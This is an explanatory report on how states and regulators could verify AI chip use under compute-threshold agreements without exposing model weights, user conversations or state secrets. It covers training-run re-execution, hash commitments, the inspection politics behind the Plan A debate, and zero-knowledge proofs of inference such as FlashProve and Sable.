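# Protecting User Data and Model Secrets When Verifying AI Compute Use

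## What verifying compute use means, and which secrets it touches

Verifying AI compute use means checking, from outside, what the owner of a large computing facility does with its AI chips. Laws and treaties that limit AI development would need such checks, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a state or company was following the rules or only claiming to. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, explains that chips are a good place to start because advanced AI needs them and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and move. The Board's definition of verification also requires that the checks not compromise the security of the AI system or its owner's proprietary information.

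Suppose the United States and China each agree to declare every training run above 10^25 arithmetic operations, a limit known as a compute threshold. Training uses data to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of enforcement mechanisms, concludes that under a compute threshold the parties must verify all compute above it. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a run at the threshold would keep about 1,160 of them running continuously for 100 days.

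The case is hypothetical, though Scher and Thiergart (2024) imagine the same two countries in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. By November 2026, the two governments had agreed only to a dialogue on "superintelligence" and a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Whether even that channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

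Under the imagined agreement, each state has to convince the other that its declared runs happened as described and that it carried out no others. The second claim is the main difficulty. The same hardware can be used to train forbidden models, train permitted ones, and answer customers' questions, so a state can show that no secret run took place only by accounting for what its chips were doing instead. Much of that account consists of customers' conversations, so a rule about training also affects the privacy of users who have nothing to do with training.

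Researchers use "prover" for the party that runs the chips and must show compliance, and "verifier" for the party that checks its claims. In an agreement between two states, each is both prover and verifier. Within one country, the prover would usually be a company and the verifier a regulator.

### Shavit's framework

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a design with three parts: one on the chip, one in the data centre and one in the supply chain. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

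The chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, interrupts the work at random moments and copies whatever portion of a model's weights is in memory. The moments have to be random because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy. The full copy goes to storage that the prover controls. The firmware also computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the copy, and either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

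In the data centre, the prover keeps a training transcript for each run. It contains the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), the random seed, the training data in the order it was used, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. At first, the verifier receives only hashes of the transcript. Later it picks segments of the run to test, and a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, re-executes them. The cluster loads the weights from step *i*, feeds in the recorded data for the next *k* steps, and compares the result with the weights the prover recorded for step *i + k*. Hardware noise makes even honest reruns differ, so the cluster reports a pass if the distance between the two sets of weights is below a small tolerance, and a fail otherwise.

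The supply-chain part is meant to stop a prover from training on chips nobody knows it has. Governments would track each chip from the factory to its owner and record it in a directory. Inspectors would pick chips from the directory at random, check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for tampering. Shavit thought this feasible because, in 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below.

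The stated aim is to give governments high confidence that nobody has used large numbers of chips for a forbidden training run, while keeping models, data and hyperparameters confidential. Shavit acknowledges gaps in this high-level design. No provably secure method existed for telling a true transcript from a forged one. Firmware has no straightforward way to tell training from other work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to stay exempt. The guarantee would also cover only the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor.

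The protocol's confidentiality depends almost entirely on the trusted cluster. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing more, could in principle replace the cluster, but Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for long training computations. The protocol also reveals a little information before the cluster does any work, because the prover may have to disclose how far the weights moved between one saved copy and the next to help the verifier choose which stretches of training to test.

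### What the verifier has to establish

Shavit wrote mainly about training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also covers large-scale deployment, meaning running models for users, and divides verification into four subgoals. If the prover's claims hold on all four, no large violation can have occurred, where "large" means work that would take thousands of high-end chips several months. Some subgoals bring the verifier much closer to secrets than others.

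| What the verifier must establish | What the check draws on | Secrets within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. Declared work is what the prover claims it is | Records of training and inference, which the verifier can test or re-execute | Weights, code, training data, prompts and answers |
| 1B. Declared work meets the rules | Tests on the models, data and code | The same, plus what the tests bring out about the model's abilities |
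| 2A. Known data centres do no undeclared work | An account of everything the chips could have done | Traffic from every customer, business volumes, government projects |
| 2B. No hidden data centres exist | Chip registers, inspections, intelligence | Locations and sizes of facilities |

A prover who wants to cheat will target the subgoal where it is least likely to be caught, so Baker and colleagues treat the whole scheme as about as strong as its weakest part. Flawless re-execution of declared runs is worth little if the prover has a second, undiscovered data centre. Small violations can also add up across subgoals, and one remedy they suggest is to set each threshold with a margin.

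Baker and colleagues separate two kinds of declaration. Declarations of ownership list who has which chips and where. Declarations of use would include weights, training and usage data, training code, and whatever else the checking protocol requires, such as intermediate results or figures on how busy the hardware was. They consider the second kind far more sensitive, since it contains the things a competitor could profit from directly. They concede that a list of sites might help an enemy choose targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, by contrast, says the tension between transparency and security is most acute where basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal something strategic. Baker and colleagues are more convincing on theft, because knowing where a rival's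 chips are doesn't let anyone rebuild its model. A government that keeps military work in the same building may still worry more about revealing the location.

The secrets belong to users, developers and governments. Prompts and answers belong to users, who are not party to the agreement and may have typed in medical questions or a client's contract. Weights, code and training data belong to the developer, as do its business volumes. A record of how many requests arrive each hour shows how a product is selling, even if every request is unreadable. State secrets are involved when a government runs its own projects on the chips, or when the developer's work is a national programme.

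Baker and colleagues propose that provers declare their compute use only through technology that preserves confidentiality. One option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that is meant to be unreadable to the machine's operator. Another is a jointly secured cluster that lets in a lot of data but lets out very little.

### Hashes and commitments

Nearly all of these schemes rely on hashes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns an input of almost any size, from one word to terabytes of weights, into 256 bits. People usually write these as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, and the rest is just as different. Nobody knows a practical way to run the function backwards or to find two inputs with the same hash.

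That makes a hash usable as a commitment, a value that fixes data in advance without revealing it. On Monday the prover gives the verifier the hash of a record. On Friday the verifier asks for the record, and a sealed facility hashes what the prover hands in. If the prover has changed even one character since Monday, the two hashes will differ. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies this to all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The verifier holds only hashes and can later challenge any of them. The design has been specified but not built. But a commitment proves only that the record has not changed. If the prover recorded something false on Monday, the hash will still match on Friday, which is why Shavit also needs re-execution.

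A plain hash can fail to hide short data. Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Is 50 mg of sertraline safe in pregnancy?", and the verifier holds the hash of that prompt. The verifier cannot reverse the hash, but it can write out the same question for 2,000 drugs and 20 doses and hash all 40,000 versions on a laptop in about a second. If one of those hashes matches the one it holds, the verifier knows the exact words of the prompt.

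A verifier could not feasibly recover a slice of a secret model's weights by hashing guesses. Shavit estimates that such a slice could take far more than 2^1,000,000 values, even after each weight is rounded to a single bit. Training data is easier to guess because much of it may come from the public web. A verifier with its own copy of a web page could hash it in the prover's format and learn whether the prover trained on it. Shavit's protocol gives the verifier sequences of hashes of individual data points and specifies no defence against such guessing.

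The standard defence is to add randomness. For each record *m* the prover draws a fresh random string *r* of 256 bits and publishes

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two end to end. To test a guess about the prompt, the verifier would now have to guess *r* as well, out of 2^256 possibilities. The prover stores *r* beside the record and, when a challenge comes, gives both to the sealed facility, which recomputes *c*. The prover is no freer to cheat than before, since it would have to find a different pair with the same hash. The string must be fresh for every record. If the prover reused it, identical prompts would produce identical hashes and the verifier could count the repeats.

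Randomness leaves two problems unsolved. First, it hides a record's contents but not its existence, so a verifier who receives one hash per request still learns how much business the prover does, unless the prover groups or pads its records. Second, a party that freely chooses "random" values can hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues raise this concern about encryption keys, which a prover could choose in a way that smuggles information past the monitors. They suggest that the prover and verifier might generate the keys together using a coin-flip protocol, so that neither controls the outcome.

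### A prover who may cheat and a verifier who may steal

An ordinary audit assumes that the auditor is honest, but verifying compute use has to guard against misconduct by both the prover and the verifier. The prover may declare a false run, pass off training as something else, forge a transcript or tamper with a chip. The verifier may use its access to copy weights or read conversations. Cankaya and colleagues require that the prover be unable to hide significant amounts of information in the traffic and that the verifier be unable to extract proprietary information from their device. These requirements are in tension, because a monitor that the verifier built and controlled would be hard for the prover to fool but would also be very effective for spying on the prover.

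How much protection is enough depends on how the parties behave, and Shavit borrows a model of that behavior from cryptography. Cryptographers had long worked with two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees, while a malicious one may do anything. Protocols that protect against semi-honest adversaries are efficient but give weak guarantees, and those that protect against malicious ones tend to be too slow to use. In 2007, Aumann and Lindell introduced a third kind in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught, which they thought was true of many parties in business and diplomacy. Shavit's prover is covert: it may gain from breaking the rule, but it will try only if it can still appear compliant. The model does not cover a state that openly leaves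 the agreement, and Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

Aumann and Lindell measure protection by a deterrence factor, ε, which is the minimum probability that the other parties detect a cheater. Their basic protocol achieves ½, and a version that needs more computation achieves 9/10. Whether a given ε deters cheating depends on what the cheater gains if undetected, *G*, and loses if caught, *L*. Cheaters gain more than they lose on average when (1 − ε)*G* > ε*L*, or ε < *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain and loss are equal, any ε above ½ is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is four times the loss, ε has to be above 80%.

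This reasoning works better for cheating by the prover than for cheating by the verifier. A large training run takes weeks or months, and Shavit points out that inspectors who set their threshold low enough can catch a violation before the run is complete. Copying a set of weights takes far less time, and the thief keeps them even if caught. Aumann and Lindell state that their guarantee does not stop a determined cheat from obtaining the other side's private data; it only provides a fair chance of catching the cheat afterwards. A developer whose model is worth billions will probably want equipment that cannot pass the weights to the verifier.

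## Why states, companies and users would refuse open inspection

Inspectors could check a data centre most thoroughly by walking in, taking the logs and reading everything on the machines. Companies, governments and users would object for different reasons.

A company would worry first about its weights. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, estimates that even the latest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, cost more than $100 million to train. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copied a secret model of that size would get the result of its training without paying for it.

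Stolen code and data show a thief how to build a model, and perhaps how to build the next one, although they don't include a working model. They are also harder than model weights to protect from a human inspector, because a good engineer can remember a new training method after reading it once, while nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes algorithmic advantages as AI companies' main protection against competitors. It predicts that people who regularly entered and left AI data centres would report most of the algorithms to their governments.

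Companies have a weaker case for hiding less detailed information. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), think most leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry's general technical metrics. They cite OpenAI's 2020 publication of the architecture, training recipe and data of its GPT-3 model. But they think some recent breakthroughs should be kept from the public, especially those that foreign companies lack.

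A government has military and intelligence secrets to protect as well. Suppose a Chinese inspector visits a cluster in Texas to confirm that a training run stayed below the agreed threshold. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, lists what such an inspector might ask for: the number of chips, how they are connected, how busy they are, the network traffic and the training workload itself. China could also use the answers to work out how quickly the United States can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. A state that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has a further reason to refuse, because its rival would learn of the lead through monitoring and have time to respond.

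The same article draws on a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed in place and easy to recognize. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international verification regime, partly because negotiators disagreed over commercial confidentiality. A large AI cluster is easy to spot, like a silo, but its use is hard to determine from outside, like a fermenter's.

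Baker and colleagues say verification methods historically had to avoid leaks that created serious security risks and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects some states to see verification as overly intrusive governance of their domestic affairs. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect on-site inspections in particular to raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty.

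Verification could harm users even if no inspector ever reads their conversations. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a scheme in which the evidence contains "business secrets and customer data". The verifier receives only commitments, while the prover stores the readable originals for as long as they are needed. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to leave a violent husband. The company may have to keep an exchange it would normally have deleted, in case of a challenge, and a hacker or a court could then obtain it. The agreement would create this risk, though encryption and short retention periods would reduce it.

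### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. According to War on the Rocks, Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. The negotiators needed inspections because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. But an inspector investigating a suspicious tremor could also look at whatever else was nearby. Each additional visit would give the Americans more assurance but also, in the Soviet view, another chance to spy.

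Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than findings from seismology. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so compromising on five might not have produced a deal.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests, which required intrusive verification, and both countries went on testing underground for decades. AI negotiators could similarly limit the construction of very large data centres, which satellites can see, without restricting what happens inside them.

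The comparison is limited because some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, whereas a race for AI might end with one side holding a lasting monopoly. AI inspection could also have a technical advantage. Nobody in 1963 could make an inspector see only the evidence of an explosion, but a machine that examines computing records might be able to release a verdict and nothing else. The article's term for this is "filterability", and it requires that the inspected party be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Whether anyone can achieve this against a hostile state is, in the article's word, "conjecture".

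### What European law already requires

Some inspectors already have legal duties of confidentiality. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and request access to them, including their source code. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and they must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

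Under Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must collect personal data for specified purposes, must not use it in ways incompatible with them, and must not keep it in identifiable form for longer than they require. Keeping a customer's prompts for treaty inspectors would be a new purpose. Article 6 allows processing that is necessary to meet a legal obligation, but the obligation has to come from EU or member state law. A treaty between the US and China would not be enough by itself, so European lawmakers would probably have to pass a law before companies could rely on it.

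These rules are better suited to inspection by a domestic regulator than by a rival state. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and in practice it would do little to deter a foreign intelligence officer.

### The surveillance objection to Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI together. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The monitoring technology does not exist yet, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years to develop. He is defending a proposal he partly wrote, although he is not listed as a co-author.

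Several critics called the plan an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Séb Krier, who has worked for the UK government, has more specific objections, which the AI Futures Project quotes in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026). He objects to network taps (devices that copy the data passing through a cable) and to the power to shut down most training compute. He thinks both give the state tools for repression, and that the planned checks would detect a government breaking the deal but would not stop it from abusing those tools.

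The AI Futures Project replies that the US government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to, and that taps would spread this power by letting the public and foreign governments see the same things. This is a reasonable answer for the code used to train models, which is the example the reply gives, but a much weaker one for user data. A government that must demand records from a company is more constrained than one that holds a permanent copy of the traffic, and US users have no obvious reason to want a foreign government to read their data too.

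Alexander answers the broader charge by comparing chips with controlled substances such as Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug. American factories that make Xanax and pharmacies that buy it must register with the government and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs only about $14. Alexander concedes that the rules are extremely burdensome for doctors and patients, who face extra forms, arguments with pharmacists and occasional shortages, but he doesn't think they have turned life into a panopticon. He expects similar rules to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent and make the chip industry one of the more annoying industries to work in. Ordinary people would not need a licence for a laptop, since the rules would mainly cover specialised chips such as the H100, which he prices at $40,000. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the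 phones and computers in the world.

This answer is persuasive for chip registration, because there are few chip factories and few companies that buy tens of thousands of chips, and inspecting them doesn't require watching anyone else. But none of the five chip rules that Alexander lists for Plan A concerns what users type. The closest requires data centres that train AI to publish basic facts about their operations and to be able to prove that they run the code they claim to run.

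The Xanax comparison also supports the critics, because pharmacies must enter each sale of a controlled drug in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Regulating an ordinary product has therefore created records on individual patients, and a log of someone's chatbot conversations could reveal far more than a list of prescriptions.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) argues that Plan A's taps would give governments physical access to unencrypted inference traffic, in a future where almost all business and politics would depend on AI. Plan A allows some services to run without storing conversations, but caps them at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide for consumers. The cap for services that store everything is 100 billion, a million times higher. Plan A would also ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030, so users could not avoid this monitoring by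 running an up-to-date model on their own machines. Alexander accepts that the ban would reduce freedom.

The transparency plan confirms part of this account. Companies would have to log high-risk uses, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, and only models behind the frontier could run without any storage. Guards would carry all the high-risk records and some ordinary ones to sites where safety researchers could study them.

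One of Plan A's authors replied to the critic that the plan would still work with far more unstored inference and without the ban on open weights. He also argued that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives. If he is right about the first point, Plan A includes more access to conversations than verifying compute requires. His reply does not rebut the critic's further point that Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop either country from abandoning the deal but nothing comparable to stop a government from dropping the privacy rules while keeping the taps.

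Baker and colleagues favour developing verification, but warn that without adequate restraint it could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise information and power. They would vet and constrain the monitoring devices, and limit oversight to work that uses thousands of chips for months. Some verification hardware could also block a chip from doing forbidden work, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The limit on scale protects a university laboratory or a hobbyist, but does little for someone who uses a popular chatbot, because the chatbot runs on the kind of large cluster they want to oversee.

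### When secrecy helps the cheater

A developer allowed to label any record confidential can use the label to hide a violation. Sealed checks also require outsiders to trust the people inside. The transparency plan considers having researchers and auditors work in a secure site, barred from leaving or sending information out. It concludes that outsiders would lose meaningful oversight and have to rely on the auditors.

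The AI Futures Project prefers "total research transparency", in which nearly all code, experiments and training runs at the leading AI projects become public almost immediately. A cheater would then have to anticipate every analysis anyone might run on the logs, which is harder than outwitting a few overworked government auditors. The group admits that secrets would escape, and roughly guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with 47% if reports were filtered and 14% if nobody could leave the site. Its members say they are not security experts and would welcome forecasts from people who are. They accept the leakage because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects.

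A writer at METR, which evaluates AI systems, argues in *total research transparency would be nice* that anything less would make it harder to know whether powerful AI systems can be trusted. The same essay describes a regime that protects weights and customer data from researchers and the public, so advocates of openness are mostly asking companies to disclose their code and methods. Companies would have good reason to resist, since the AI Futures Project itself says, in its reply to Krier, that its policies would dramatically cut their profits. Public logs would also reveal nothing about undeclared data centres.

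### What governments are being asked to fund

Researchers disagree widely about how hard it would be to build checks that protect secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would require special-purpose verification hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified, where computers could examine private records without exposing them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that the most optimistic experts thought verification hardware would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it was impossible.

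In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, made six recommendations on verification. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to lead a consortium with industry that would build prototypes, arrange shared hardware for testing and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. CAISI would also run prize competitions funded by philanthropists. The military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation would set up their own research programmes. The sixth recommendation is that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute unilaterally. This would not need the other state's consent, but that state would have no say over what the agencies collect.

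Fist and colleagues, who wrote the institute's proposals, are not certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm. They want the technology ready in case governments decide to slow development, and they rule out any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. Baker and colleagues also propose pilot programmes and red-teaming, in which hired attackers try to defeat a system before anyone relies on it.

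The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, is a possible source of money. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026), it would give CAISI $100 million a year and set up independent organisations to audit AI companies. The $100 million would have to pay for all of CAISI's work, including testing AI models.

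## Cryptographic proofs that a given model produced an answer

A company that runs a language model can attach a mathematical proof to an answer, showing which model produced it. The verifier can check the proof on its own computer without seeing the weights or having to trust the company, the chips that ran the model or the firm that made those chips.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares cryptographic proofs with trusted hardware, re-execution and statistical fingerprints of the computation. Trusted hardware requires the verifier to trust the chip's maker. Re-execution and fingerprints require someone other than the prover to hold the model's weights. A proof relies only on cryptographic assumptions, and anyone can check it at any later time.

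This would suit the imagined agreement between the United States and China. Chinese engineers could write their own checking program and run it on a Chinese computer, and the American company would give them only one file per answer. A third country could check the same files ten years later.

The obstacle to using such proofs has been how slow they are to compute. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a research meeting, computing them has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than inference, but research groups have been closing the gap over the past two years.

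### What a proof has to guarantee

Suppose a company has published a commitment to a model, and a user asks that model for the capital of France. The company wants to prove that the committed model, given this question, answers "Paris".

Completeness means that if the statement is true, the company can produce a proof that passes. Soundness means that if the statement is false, for example because a cheaper model wrote the answer, the company has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. Solberg puts this chance at 2^−103, or about one in 10^31, for the Sable system. The soundness guarantee assumes that the company can't break the underlying cryptography, for example by finding two inputs with the same hash.

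A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim it proves. To test for this, cryptographers ask whether someone who has never seen the weights could write a fake proof that looks just like a real one. If so, a real proof can't contain information about the weights. This doesn't contradict soundness, because writing the fake requires choosing the verifier's random questions in advance, which a real prover can't do.

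Checking the proof must also take much less computing than the original computation. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) lists this among the four conditions for Anthropic's system. Cryptographers call a proof with all these properties a zkSNARK, short for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Non-interactive" means that the prover sends a single file and the verifier doesn't need to ask it anything.

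### From the weights to a short proof

The prover commits to the weights once, before answering any questions. Sable uses a commitment that the prover can open in small parts, because the verifier could check an ordinary hash of the weights only by seeing the whole file. An error-correcting code stretches each list of weights to twice its length, so that changing even one weight changes more than half of the stretched list. The prover hashes the pieces, combines the hashes in a tree until one remains, and publishes that one. The verifier can later ask for a few random entries and check them against the published hash. A prover who substituted other weights would fail many of these checks.

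Next, the prover has to express the model's work as equations over whole numbers. For example, if 128 stands for 1, a weight of 0.37 is rounded to 47. The system's designers must also set every rounding rule in advance, so that each input has exactly one correct output.

The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, as hours wrap around at 12. If the prime were 97, then 50 + 60 would come to 13, and a cheater could pass off 13 as the true sum. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion. Computers can handle a prime of that size quickly, but a big model's intermediate results can approach it. Solberg calculates that a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2^29, about a quarter of the prime. Sable therefore attaches limits to every equation so that nothing wraps.

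Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, which consists of many sums of products. Sable proves that these sums are correct with a method called sumcheck. Suppose the weights are *w* = (2, 3, 1, 4), the inputs are *x* = (5, 1, 2, 3), and the prover claims that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives 27.

The prover splits each list in half and draws a straight line from the first half to the second:

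*w*(*t*) = (2 − *t*, 3 + *t*) and *x*(*t*) = (5 − 3*t*, 1 + 2*t*).

At *t* = 0 these are the first halves of the lists, and at *t* = 1 they are the second halves. The prover multiplies them, adds up, and sends the result to the verifier:

*g*(*t*) = (2 − *t*)(5 − 3*t*) + (3 + *t*)(1 + 2*t*) = 13 − 4*t* + 5*t*².

The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 13 + 14 = 27. It then picks a random *t*, say 3, and computes *g*(3) = 46. The prover must now show that the products of matching entries in the shorter lists *w*(3) = (−1, 6) and *x*(3) = (−4, 7) add up to 46.

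The prover and verifier repeat the process. The lines are now −1 + 7*s* and −4 + 11*s*, and the prover sends their product, *h*(*s*) = 4 − 39*s* + 77*s*². The verifier checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 4 + 42 = 46, picks *s* = 2 and gets *h*(2) = 234. Each list has shrunk to one number, 13 for the weights and 18 for the inputs, and 13 × 18 = 234, which matches *h*(2). The verifier checks the 13 against the commitment to the weights. The 18 is a claim about the previous layer's output, which the prover proves in the same way. The checks continue backwards through the model until they reach the prompt.

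A prover that falsely claimed 28 would have to send a different formula in the first round. It could send 13 − 3*t* + 5*t*², which passes the first check because 13 + 15 = 28. But at *t* = 3 that formula gives 49 and the true one gives 46, so the prover must then defend another false claim. Two different quadratics can agree at no more than two points, and Sable draws its random numbers from a set of about 2^124.

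The savings grow with the size of the problem. Sumcheck reduces lists of 32,768 numbers to single numbers in 15 rounds, and the prover sends only three numbers a round. To cover a whole matrix, the verifier combines its rows and columns using random multipliers, which turns the matrix multiplication into one long sum. The prover can do without a live verifier by hashing everything it has sent so far and using the hash as the next random number, which it can't know until it has fixed those messages.

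Some steps in a language model are hard to write as multiplications and additions. Softmax, for example, turns scores into probabilities using exponentials. The prover instead looks up the answers in a public table and proves that every input-output pair it used appears in the table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries, one for each possible 16-bit input.

Sable checks its lookups with fractions. Suppose a table contains 10, 20 and 30, and the prover looked up 10 once and 30 twice. The prover adds 1/(*X* − *a*) for every value *a* that it looked up, and the total should match one built from the table and the counts:

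1/(*X* − 10) + 1/(*X* − 30) + 1/(*X* − 30) = 1/(*X* − 10) + 2/(*X* − 30).

The verifier tests this at a random *X*. If the prover had used 25, the left side would contain 1/(*X* − 25), and nothing built from the table could match it. But the counts can wrap around too. If a prover used 25 a number of times equal to the prime, its terms would add up to zero. This is a practical problem because a text of 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) needs about 700 billion lookups in the model that Solberg tested. Sable therefore checks its lookups in batches smaller than the prime.

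### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's security team built the system with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and released the code for anyone to use. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, FlashProve is a research prototype, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its products.

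The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with about 400 billion weights, which a third party had compressed to four bits each. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model, in this case about 17 billion weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives Anthropic's main measurements:

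| | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary serving software | About 72 times as much across the runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

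Each commitment can hide the weights for only a limited number of proofs, so the prover has to repeat it after 16 million requests. The proving speed of about nine seconds per request is an average for batches of 24. A single request takes 58.8 seconds, according to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different checking method that shares its name with Meta's model.

The overhead figures compare FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for running models. They include only the time vLLM takes to process a prompt. Generating a reply usually takes more GPU time per token than processing a prompt, so the ratio for a whole service would probably be lower.

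At 110 tokens a second per H100, a service that handled 100 million requests of 1,024 tokens a day would still need about 10,800 H100s running continuously to prove every answer. The benchmark implies that about 150 H100s could read the same text. Proving one answer in a hundred would take about 108.

Even so, FlashProve is much faster than earlier systems. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison with one of them, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens a second on another model but has not published its code.

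Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, but the proofs don't fully cover the software. The fast C++ verifier has no formal guarantee, although it agreed with a slower Lean verifier on every test. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, Lean protocol and working code all describe the same system. The prover software has no formal proof either. A bug in it couldn't make a sound verifier accept a false answer, but it could leak the weights, because this software is what hides them.

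FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of prompt and reply combined, far fewer than many real conversations contain. It works only on mixture-of-experts models and hides the model's weights but not its architecture. By default, a proof covers only one token, the one the model ranks as most likely to come next. Ticong reports that checking every token of a reply made no measurable difference to speed, though Solberg notes that this option applies a looser test.

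### Sable, NanoZK and earlier systems

Sable, which Solberg built at the company MoonMath.ai, proves more about each answer but doesn't hide the weights. A proof covers every token of the reply, the rule for when to stop, and any random choices the model made. FlashProve doesn't check random choices, and it would accept a reply the provider had cut short. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens. It took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove a 4,096-token text on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion weights. Solberg prices such a proof at 6.4 cents and says making one takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

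Because Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, enough of them would expose a secret model's weights. Solberg intends the current version for open-weight models. The proofs are also large, about 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens, though a single processor core can check one in 19 seconds.

NanoZK, by contrast, hides the weights and produces small proofs. Wang, at the University of Southern California, splits a model into layers, proves each one separately, and uses a chain of hashes to show that each layer started from the previous layer's output. Each layer has two main parts, and the proof for each part is under 4 KB. A full proof for a 12-layer model would be about 83 KB. But Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, and even GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, has a width of 768. Wang projects that proving one pass through GPT-2 Small would take 14 minutes with a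 GPU. NanoZK isn't meant for live conversation, and so far it provides little evidence about frontier models.

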